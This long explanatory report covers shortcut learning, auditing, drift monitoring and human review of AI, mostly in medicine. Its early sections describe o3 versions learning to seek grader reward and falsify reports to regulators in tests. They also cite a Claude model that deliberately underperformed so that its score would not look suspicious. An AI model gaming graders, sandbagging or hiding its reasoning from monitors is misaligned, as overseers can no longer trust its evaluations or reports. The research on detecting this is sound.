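|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages can hide changes near 0% and 100%, so the researchers mainly compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). By this measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. The late version's 9% would look like good behaviour in an ordinary honesty test, but it depended on what the model had learned about the grader.

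The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of programming tasks. These versions of o3 also hadn't received the safety training that a released model receives, so the percentages don't describe a public product.

Other models differ widely. Training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader on one coding habit from 33 to 86 percentage points, but in Kimi K2.5 the shift rose only from 2 to 15. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase reward-seeking but doesn't always, so developers have to measure it in each model.

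### Why more varied training can strengthen a shortcut

The usual remedy for a shortcut is more varied training data. If half of the hospitals in the training set tag only healthy patients, the tag stops predicting illness and the model has to use something else. Rosu and Wang's harmless models had the same effect because they made the claim "this model is hiding something" sometimes false.

Reward-seeking is different because every reinforcement learning environment has a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well in every environment, so adding more environments does not select against this strategy.

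Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

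A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose developers can run one million practice attempts. With 10 environments, each gets 100,000 attempts, enough for the model to learn local rules that succeed 90% of the time. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 100, and the local rules succeed 60% of the time. A model that works out what the grader checks succeeds 80% of the time in every environment, whether there are 10 or 10,000, because practice in one helps in all the others.

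If each round of training changes a strategy's odds in proportion to its success rate, the odds of the grader strategy shrink by about 11% per round with 10 environments and grow by a third per round with 10,000. With 10,000 environments, the strategy would grow from 1% of attempts to half of them after 16 rounds. This result assumes that skill at reading graders carries over between environments. Careful reasoning about the task also carries over, so a greater variety of environments favours it too, and the framework does not imply that reward-seeking must become the dominant strategy.

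The o3 experiment doesn't test this prediction, because it followed one training run and did not compare varied training with narrow training. But the prediction gives developers a reason to check what all their environments have in common before they add more. Adding environments that share a flaw won't reveal it, just as testing a chest-scan classifier at ten hospitals that all tag their emergency scans won't reveal whether it relies on the tag. The informative cases are those where the grader rewards something different from what the developers want.

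### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors can sometimes learn from it which features the model used. For example, late versions of o3 wrote that they were choosing what the grader would reward, and then did so. Højmark and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution. The model had written that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

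An incriminating chain of thought is much stronger evidence of misbehavior than an innocent one is of good behavior. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader's preferences in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on them in 39% to 42%. At least a sixth of the transcripts in which they acted on those preferences therefore didn't mention them. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text referred to grading.

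Written reasoning can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The models in *The Illusion of Readiness* produced convincing medical explanations that contained flaws. A reader who checks only whether an explanation sounds right may trust an answer that came from a shortcut.

Training can also make the text harder to read. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. Chains of thought drifted into strange or apparently meaningless language when models learned tasks that the original model could not do. Koller proved that this kind of training allows unlimited drift, unlike training on example answers, and that limiting the drift also limits the expected reward. Developers may therefore have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable. Readable reasoning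 can still be false, so readability alone would not make it reliable evidence.

Auditors can treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose a model rejects 200 loan applications, and the stated reason is always that the applicant's income is too low. Raising the income, with everything else unchanged, reverses 30 of the decisions, while changing only the postcode reverses 110. The postcode therefore affected those 110 decisions, even though none of the stated reasons mentioned it.

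## Monitoring a model after deployment

An audit describes a model at the time of testing, but the conditions of use keep changing afterwards. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds, yet the AUC of all four fell. The largest drop was from 0.86 to 0.79, and the smallest, from 0.84 to 0.82, could be due to chance. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this figure is not the share of deployed tools that will get worse.

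### What can change

The distribution of the inputs, P(X), can change. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of laboratory values that shift because of new instruments. Such a change makes a shortcut fail when the feature it relies on disappears or starts to appear in more inputs. The network that relies mainly on the hospital tag is 94.7% accurate while clerks tag only emergency scans, but its accuracy drops to 65% if they start tagging every scan.

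The share of each outcome, P(Y), can also change, for example when a flu season makes pneumonia more common. The model may catch the same proportion of ill patients as before, but its risk estimates will be too low.

Finally, the link between input and outcome, P(Y | X), can change. A shortcut fails this way when its feature still appears in the data but no longer predicts the outcome as it did. Suppose the hospital in the asthma example stops sending asthmatics to intensive care. Their admission records would look the same, but 25% of them would die instead of 8%. A new definition of the outcome, such as revised criteria for diagnosing a disease, can have a similar effect.

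Researchers call it covariate shift when P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, label shift when P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, and concept drift when P(Y | X) changes.

### Checking the inputs

The simplest monitor checks whether the model is running at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms. Weekly counts showed that two had stopped running. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a series of images, so the software no longer sent those images to the algorithm. The clinic also gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before.

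Missing inputs are also worth counting. In Kopanitsa's study, the risk estimates of all four systems got worse as more inputs were missing, while changes in patient demographics had almost no association with the decline. The link to missing inputs is only a correlation, but it is plausibly causal, because many of the missing inputs were recent vital signs and laboratory results.

A drift test compares recent inputs with the training data. The population stability index (PSI), common in banking, is Σ(a − b) ln(a/b) over bins of a feature's values, where a and b are each bin's share of the recent and the training cases. Many teams treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift, regardless of how much the model relies on the feature. If the share of scans with a tag rises from 50% to 70%, the PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17, so there is no alarm. But if all the extra tags are on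 healthy patients' scans, the network's accuracy falls from 94.7% to 81.5%.

Drift tests can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records, drawing each day's cases from the reference data so that any alarm was false. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Sampling variation explains the difference, because with ten bins and n cases the PSI of an unchanged feature averages about 9/n, or 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200.

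The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better. It averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size and detected up to 90% of the days with drift when Singh shifted the ages in the data. A third test, maximum mean discrepancy, also had few false alarms but detected almost none of the real shifts.

With a large enough sample, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

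Images have no data columns to test for drift, so monitoring software tests substitutes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a tool that combines scanner metadata, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed version of each image into one drift score.

### Tracking the audit's suspects

If an audit has confirmed a shortcut, the team can monitor that feature directly. For the tag, this requires a program that recognises tags and counts them each week. The team should also record what the tag occurs with, because its meaning can change while its frequency stays the same.

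Suppose the hospital moves its tags from the emergency ward to the outpatient clinic, so that they appear on 5% of ill patients' scans and 95% of healthy patients' scans. Half of all scans still have a tag and half show a lung shadow, so checking how often either feature appears on its own would not reveal the change. But the share of scans with both falls from 41% to 9%, assuming as before that errors in the tag and the shadow are independent. The network's accuracy falls from 94.7% to about 35%.

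### Estimating accuracy without labels

A team without correct answers for new cases can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, start with labelled cases from before deployment. If the model gets 90% of these right, they find the confidence level that 90% of the cases exceed, say 0.75. If 82% of this month's cases exceed 0.75, the estimated accuracy is 82%. In their tests, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, introduced MOVAL, a tool that corrects the confidence separately for each class, which helps when one class is rare.

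These estimates are least reliable where a shortcut fails, because the model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Test data | Average of ten methods | Confidence threshold |
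|---|---|---|
| Photos with artificial distortions (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Ill women's chest X-rays (CheXpert) | −0.25 | 0.05 |

The last three rows are subgroups where a spurious correlation from the training data doesn't hold. Yu and colleagues suggest that models label blond men "not blond" with high confidence because most blond people in the training data were women. In their tests on subgroups without a strong spurious correlation, five of the methods averaged between 0.64 and 0.79, but those subgroups came from a different dataset, so the comparison is only suggestive. One method did well on Waterbirds (0.83) but ranked the models in almost reverse order on CheXpert (−0.75), so a team can't safely choose a method based on one good result.

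Disagreement between models is another possible warning. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to monitor a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. On 2,919 scans, the detector was right 80% of the time overall and 91% of the time when all five models agreed with it. But all five also agreed with 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%, mostly on scans with very faint bleeding or something that looked like bleeding. Models that share a shortcut would also agree on errors, since five networks trained on the first hospital's scans would all learn to use the tag and be wrong about the same patients.

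### What no label-free monitor can detect

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that label-free methods commonly assume that P(Y | X) has stayed the same. Another assumption can give a very different answer from the same data. Take again the model that catches 98% of ill patients and clears 70% of healthy ones. When half the patients are ill, it is 84% accurate and flags 64% of them all. One month it flags only 36.8%. There are at least two possible explanations:

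- Illness has become rarer, affecting 10% of patients, and the model still catches 98% of the ill and clears 70% of the healthy. Its accuracy is now 73%.
- A flag means what it did before, so 77% of flagged patients are ill and 97% of the others are healthy. Its accuracy is now 90%.

A team that has only the flags can't tell which is true. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, a team can work out accuracy from unlabelled data only if its assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine P(Y | X) in the new data.

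Solozobov illustrates the limit with 1.37 million loans. Changing the applicants' features strongly shifted the monitors' readings, but changing only which borrowers defaulted had no effect on any of them. This result was inevitable because none of the monitors uses loan outcomes.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with changes inserted at known points. A detector that used only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the features were suddenly shuffled, but its average rank was 13.1 when one class's labels were swapped for another's. SEED, which tracks the model's errors, had average ranks of 2.7 and 1.1 on the same two tests. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual. The benchmark also gave SEED an advantage by supplying the correct answer immediately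 after each prediction, which few real systems can do.

### Labelling a random sample

The remaining option is to pay someone to find the correct answers for some recent cases. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the number of cases needed is about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires (0.830/0.1)², or 69 cases. If the fall affects only a subgroup that makes up 5% of the traffic, a random sample needs about 1,380 cases to include 69 from that subgroup.

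| Fall in accuracy | Cases needed from the affected group | Random cases needed if the group is 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 5,060 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,380 |
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 400 |

These figures apply only if the team examines the subgroup separately. If it looks only at overall accuracy, a ten-point fall in a subgroup that makes up 5% of cases lowers the total from 90% to 89.5%, which takes about 22,600 labelled cases to detect.

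At five minutes a scan, a radiologist needs 115 hours to label 1,380 scans but less than six to label 69. The team should therefore use the audit's list of suspected spurious correlations to choose which scans to label. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, for example, the team should label X-rays without drains. It still needs to label a small random sample as well, because the list may be incomplete.

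Random checks matter most when no person would otherwise review the cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal. Reports of harm are unlikely to be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

Repeated tests also produce false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, even if accuracy never changes. Sequential tests account for the repetition. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one that limits false alarms and responds only when performance drops too far, not whenever the inputs change.

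The team should use the labels to check calibration (whether 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome) as well as AUC, which measures only the ranking. In one of Kopanitsa's systems, AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, but the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when its estimates are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports the results of running a hospital-admission model on six years of later records. AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

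### Late labels and feedback

The correct answers needed to check a model's predictions often arrive late. They took one to three days for Kopanitsa's model of patient deterioration and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic model. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. With a 90-day delay, a fraud model that makes 1,000 decisions a day will have made 90,000 before the first answer arrives. During that time, the main protection is to check the model's inputs and track suspected spurious correlations.

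The model's predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would otherwise return, and doctors arrange follow-up visits that prevent half of those returns. The records show only 20 returns, so the share of correct flags seems to have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though the model predicts as well as before.

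A deployed model can appear to improve because acting on its predictions harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that starts using a model to limit radiotherapy to the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group survive for six months. When the hospital stops treating the fast-growing group, their survival falls to 30%. The model's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the patients with poor predictions now do much worse. The paper proves that, in a simple setting where everyone was previously treated and treatment helps every group, withholding treatment from patients with poor predictions never lowers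 the AUC.

Retraining on such outcomes can make the error worse. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model gives a patient a 9% chance of survival, just below the 10% required to receive treatment with a machine that oxygenates the blood. The patient dies without it, and the retrained model predicts even lower survival for similar patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a model retrained after successful treatment may underestimate the risk for untreated patients, which is how the asthma rule arose.

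To judge or retrain a model fairly, the team needs outcomes that the model's predictions did not influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses treating some patients without the model's scores, though these patients lose any benefit the model provides. When two treatments are acceptable, doctors can assign them at random, an option Feng and colleagues examine. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test that a team can repeat over time to check whether predictions are changing outcomes.

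### When to investigate, restrict or stop

The team should set its limits before deployment, name someone with the power to act on them, and keep a working alternative to the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping, and treats retraining as an option only after someone has found the cause. The limits could look like this:

| Evidence | Response |
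|---|---|
| An input check fails, or a suspected feature changes in frequency or in what it occurs with | Investigate, and label about 70 of the affected cases |
| Labels show that accuracy in one subgroup has fallen below its limit | Stop using the model for that subgroup |
| Overall accuracy or the rate of dangerous errors is worse than without the model, or nobody can tell which cases are affected | Switch the model off |

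An alarm from a general drift test is enough reason to investigate a model but not to shut it down, because most such alarms may be harmless. The limit for shutting a model down should depend on how well the alternative performs. If doctors working alone are right 85% of the time, a model that replaces their judgement should not stay in use if it is right only 80% of the time.

Checking a model against a limit also requires enough data. *AEGIS*, a system for governing medical AI, rejects a sepsis model if its sensitivity is below 0.65 and sends it for clinical review if its sensitivity is between 0.65 and 0.66. Measuring sensitivity to within one percentage point takes about 8,700 sepsis cases. The AEGIS test set has only 4,067 patients, including those without sepsis, so it is too small to distinguish reliably between the two limits.

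Once an audit has confirmed a shortcut, the team can act before any labels arrive. If clerks start to tag every scan, the hospital already knows that the network will do badly, so it should stop using the network that day and label cases afterwards to measure the harm.

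## What human reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers often fail to notice a model's mistakes in trials with deliberately wrong outputs. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

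### A model that relied on age

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a close version of the premise that people will notice a shortcut. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

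The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a normally trained model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers had trained it to predict age, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

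Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the AI's predictions changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps that visibly highlighted the wrong part of the body recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which could be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even the top of the interval is well below the full loss. This matters for policy because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can check it.

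A biased prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a normal one raised it. By these figures, a model without heatmaps would lower their average accuracy once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased, since 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) is 0.20.

Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore shows how well people spot a shortcut when they look at single cases, as most reviewers do.

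Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, showing similar past cases or naming the concepts a model had used was associated with better decisions. That fits the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, where only people given both concept scores and a warning rejected the defective model. The review describes the evidence as methodologically fragile.

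### Wrong suggestions on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists would resist bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed a suggested rating with each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

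| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In this experiment the researchers, not an AI, chose the suggestions, though the radiologists believed a machine had produced them. The figures therefore describe how people respond to advice, not how any product performs. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. It is hard to say whether radiologists would rely on suggestions more or less in practice, because a system that is rarely wrong may earn more trust than this one did.

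The comparison also exaggerates the harm, because the radiologists never rated the images unaided. If the inexperienced group would have got 65% right alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points and correct ones raised it by 15.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected readers much better here than on the mammograms, but with so few readers in each group, the difference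 could easily be chance.

Both experiments used suggestions that a reader could see and question, but when a model overlooks a disease, there is no suggestion to question. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The test set contained unusually many errors, but the result suggests that readers treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that there is no cancer.

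None of this is unique to machines. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

### Training and warnings

If people accept bad advice because they think too highly of AI, teaching them about its errors should help. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

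About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

Those averages cover all six cases, though only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole 14.4-point gap comes from the cases with flawed advice, where accuracy was about 29 points lower, at roughly 62%. So trained physicians probably still got most of those cases right, but their accuracy was nearly a third lower than with good advice. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of flawed advice.

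Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran three experiments on warnings. Participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease by whether most cells were dark or light, a rule people can apply well without help. They saw 60 samples with suggestions from a fictitious AI whose errors all went in the same direction, then 25 without suggestions.

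In the first experiment, 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was correct 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later classified samples alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced how much people repeated the AI's bias when working alone.

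The third experiment added a group that worked without AI throughout. The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI's help still made more errors than people without it. Students applying a rule about coloured cells are also very different from radiologists. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays despite being told that the system was unreliable.

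A general warning doesn't tell a reviewer which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

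The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. If most of it did, the physicians' success depended partly on three more models, which can all make the same error. All five models monitoring the brain-bleeding detector, for example, agreed with it on nearly a quarter of its errors. A traffic light would be green for any error that the rating models shared.

### Errors that doctors stopped

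Reviewers did much better in a simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses presented as an AI's recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give them. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe.

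The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse argued against a physician's decision, the physician gave way only 5% of the time.

The errors were probably easier to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme and because the physicians had chosen their own dose before they saw the AI's, so a very different one stood out. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses may have inflated the figure. Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians support this explanation. These physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and the monitor to find out what was wrong.

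The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped would matter a lot in daily use, where unsafe advice should be rare. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 17 of them, along with 284 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation is harmless if the physician's own dose is just as good, but only about one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose.

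### Does the reviewer improve on the model?

The earlier rule for when review is worthwhile left out the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. As before, e is the model's error rate and c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct. If w is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, review raises accuracy only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who corrects half of the errors.

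| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct outputs the reviewer can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| 90% | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 98% | 10 | 10 of 980 (1.0%) |

The better the model, the more careful a reviewer has to be about overruling it. (An organisation may still accept lower accuracy if the errors that reviewers correct are much more harmful than the ones they introduce.)

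A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vicente and Matute note that the meta-analysis also found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

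The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from screening. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two readings. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, 1.76 with the standard method). In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious tissue, compared with 40.4% without it.

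These benefits are large, but both trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not. The results show that AI can help a doctor. To test whether a doctor's check improves on the AI, the trials would have needed a third group in which the AI worked alone.

Long use of AI may also weaken reviewers' own skills. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres where 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted ones afterwards. The study covered only three months on each side, and doctors were not assigned at random, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a catch rate measured at launch will overstate how much the reviewer catches a year later.

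### When the AI does better alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. A later trial, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), found a modest improvement when physicians received the information in stages.

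Sánchez suggests that the difference from screening comes from how easily a doctor can check the output. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a physician checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness has to work through the case again. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), which found that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify.

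The gap between doctors and AI has since widened on some tests. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, also described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system decides what to ask about a patient and which tests to order, and revises its theories as results arrive (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to the Korean article *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (Park, 2026). On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

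If physicians reviewed this system's answers to the hardest cases and always substituted their own, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. If they corrected 30% of its errors, they would fix about five cases in 100. Accuracy would still fall if they also replaced more than about 6% of its correct answers with wrong ones. A generalist who is usually wrong about such cases would find it hard to be that selective.

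The cases were simulations, however. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulations worked in an earlier version of the study. The physician or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient and must ask for everything else. One language model has the full case file and answers only what the physician or AI asks. If the file lacks the result of a requested test, the model invents one that fits the case. Another language model decides whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one. Physicians checked 508 of the first model's answers and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

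A set-up like this leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as dealing with patients who forget a symptom or look worse than their notes suggest. The hard cases all come from a journal's teaching series, so they don't measure how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. Park also reports TechCrunch's criticism that the physicians worked without specialists, who would normally handle such cases. A similar caution applies to another 2026 study in *Science*, in which a language model outperformed doctors. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give second opinions, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

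The simulation also removes most sources of shortcuts because it presents findings as clean text, without scanner noise, hospital tags or clerical input. A system could score 83% in the simulation and still contain an image model that fails at another hospital. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where such problems could appear.

### Why shortcut errors get past a reviewer

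The network that relies mainly on the hospital tag gets 53 of 1,000 scans wrong, including 34 of the 50 where the tag and the illness don't match. A reviewer who sees one of those 34 errors has several disadvantages.

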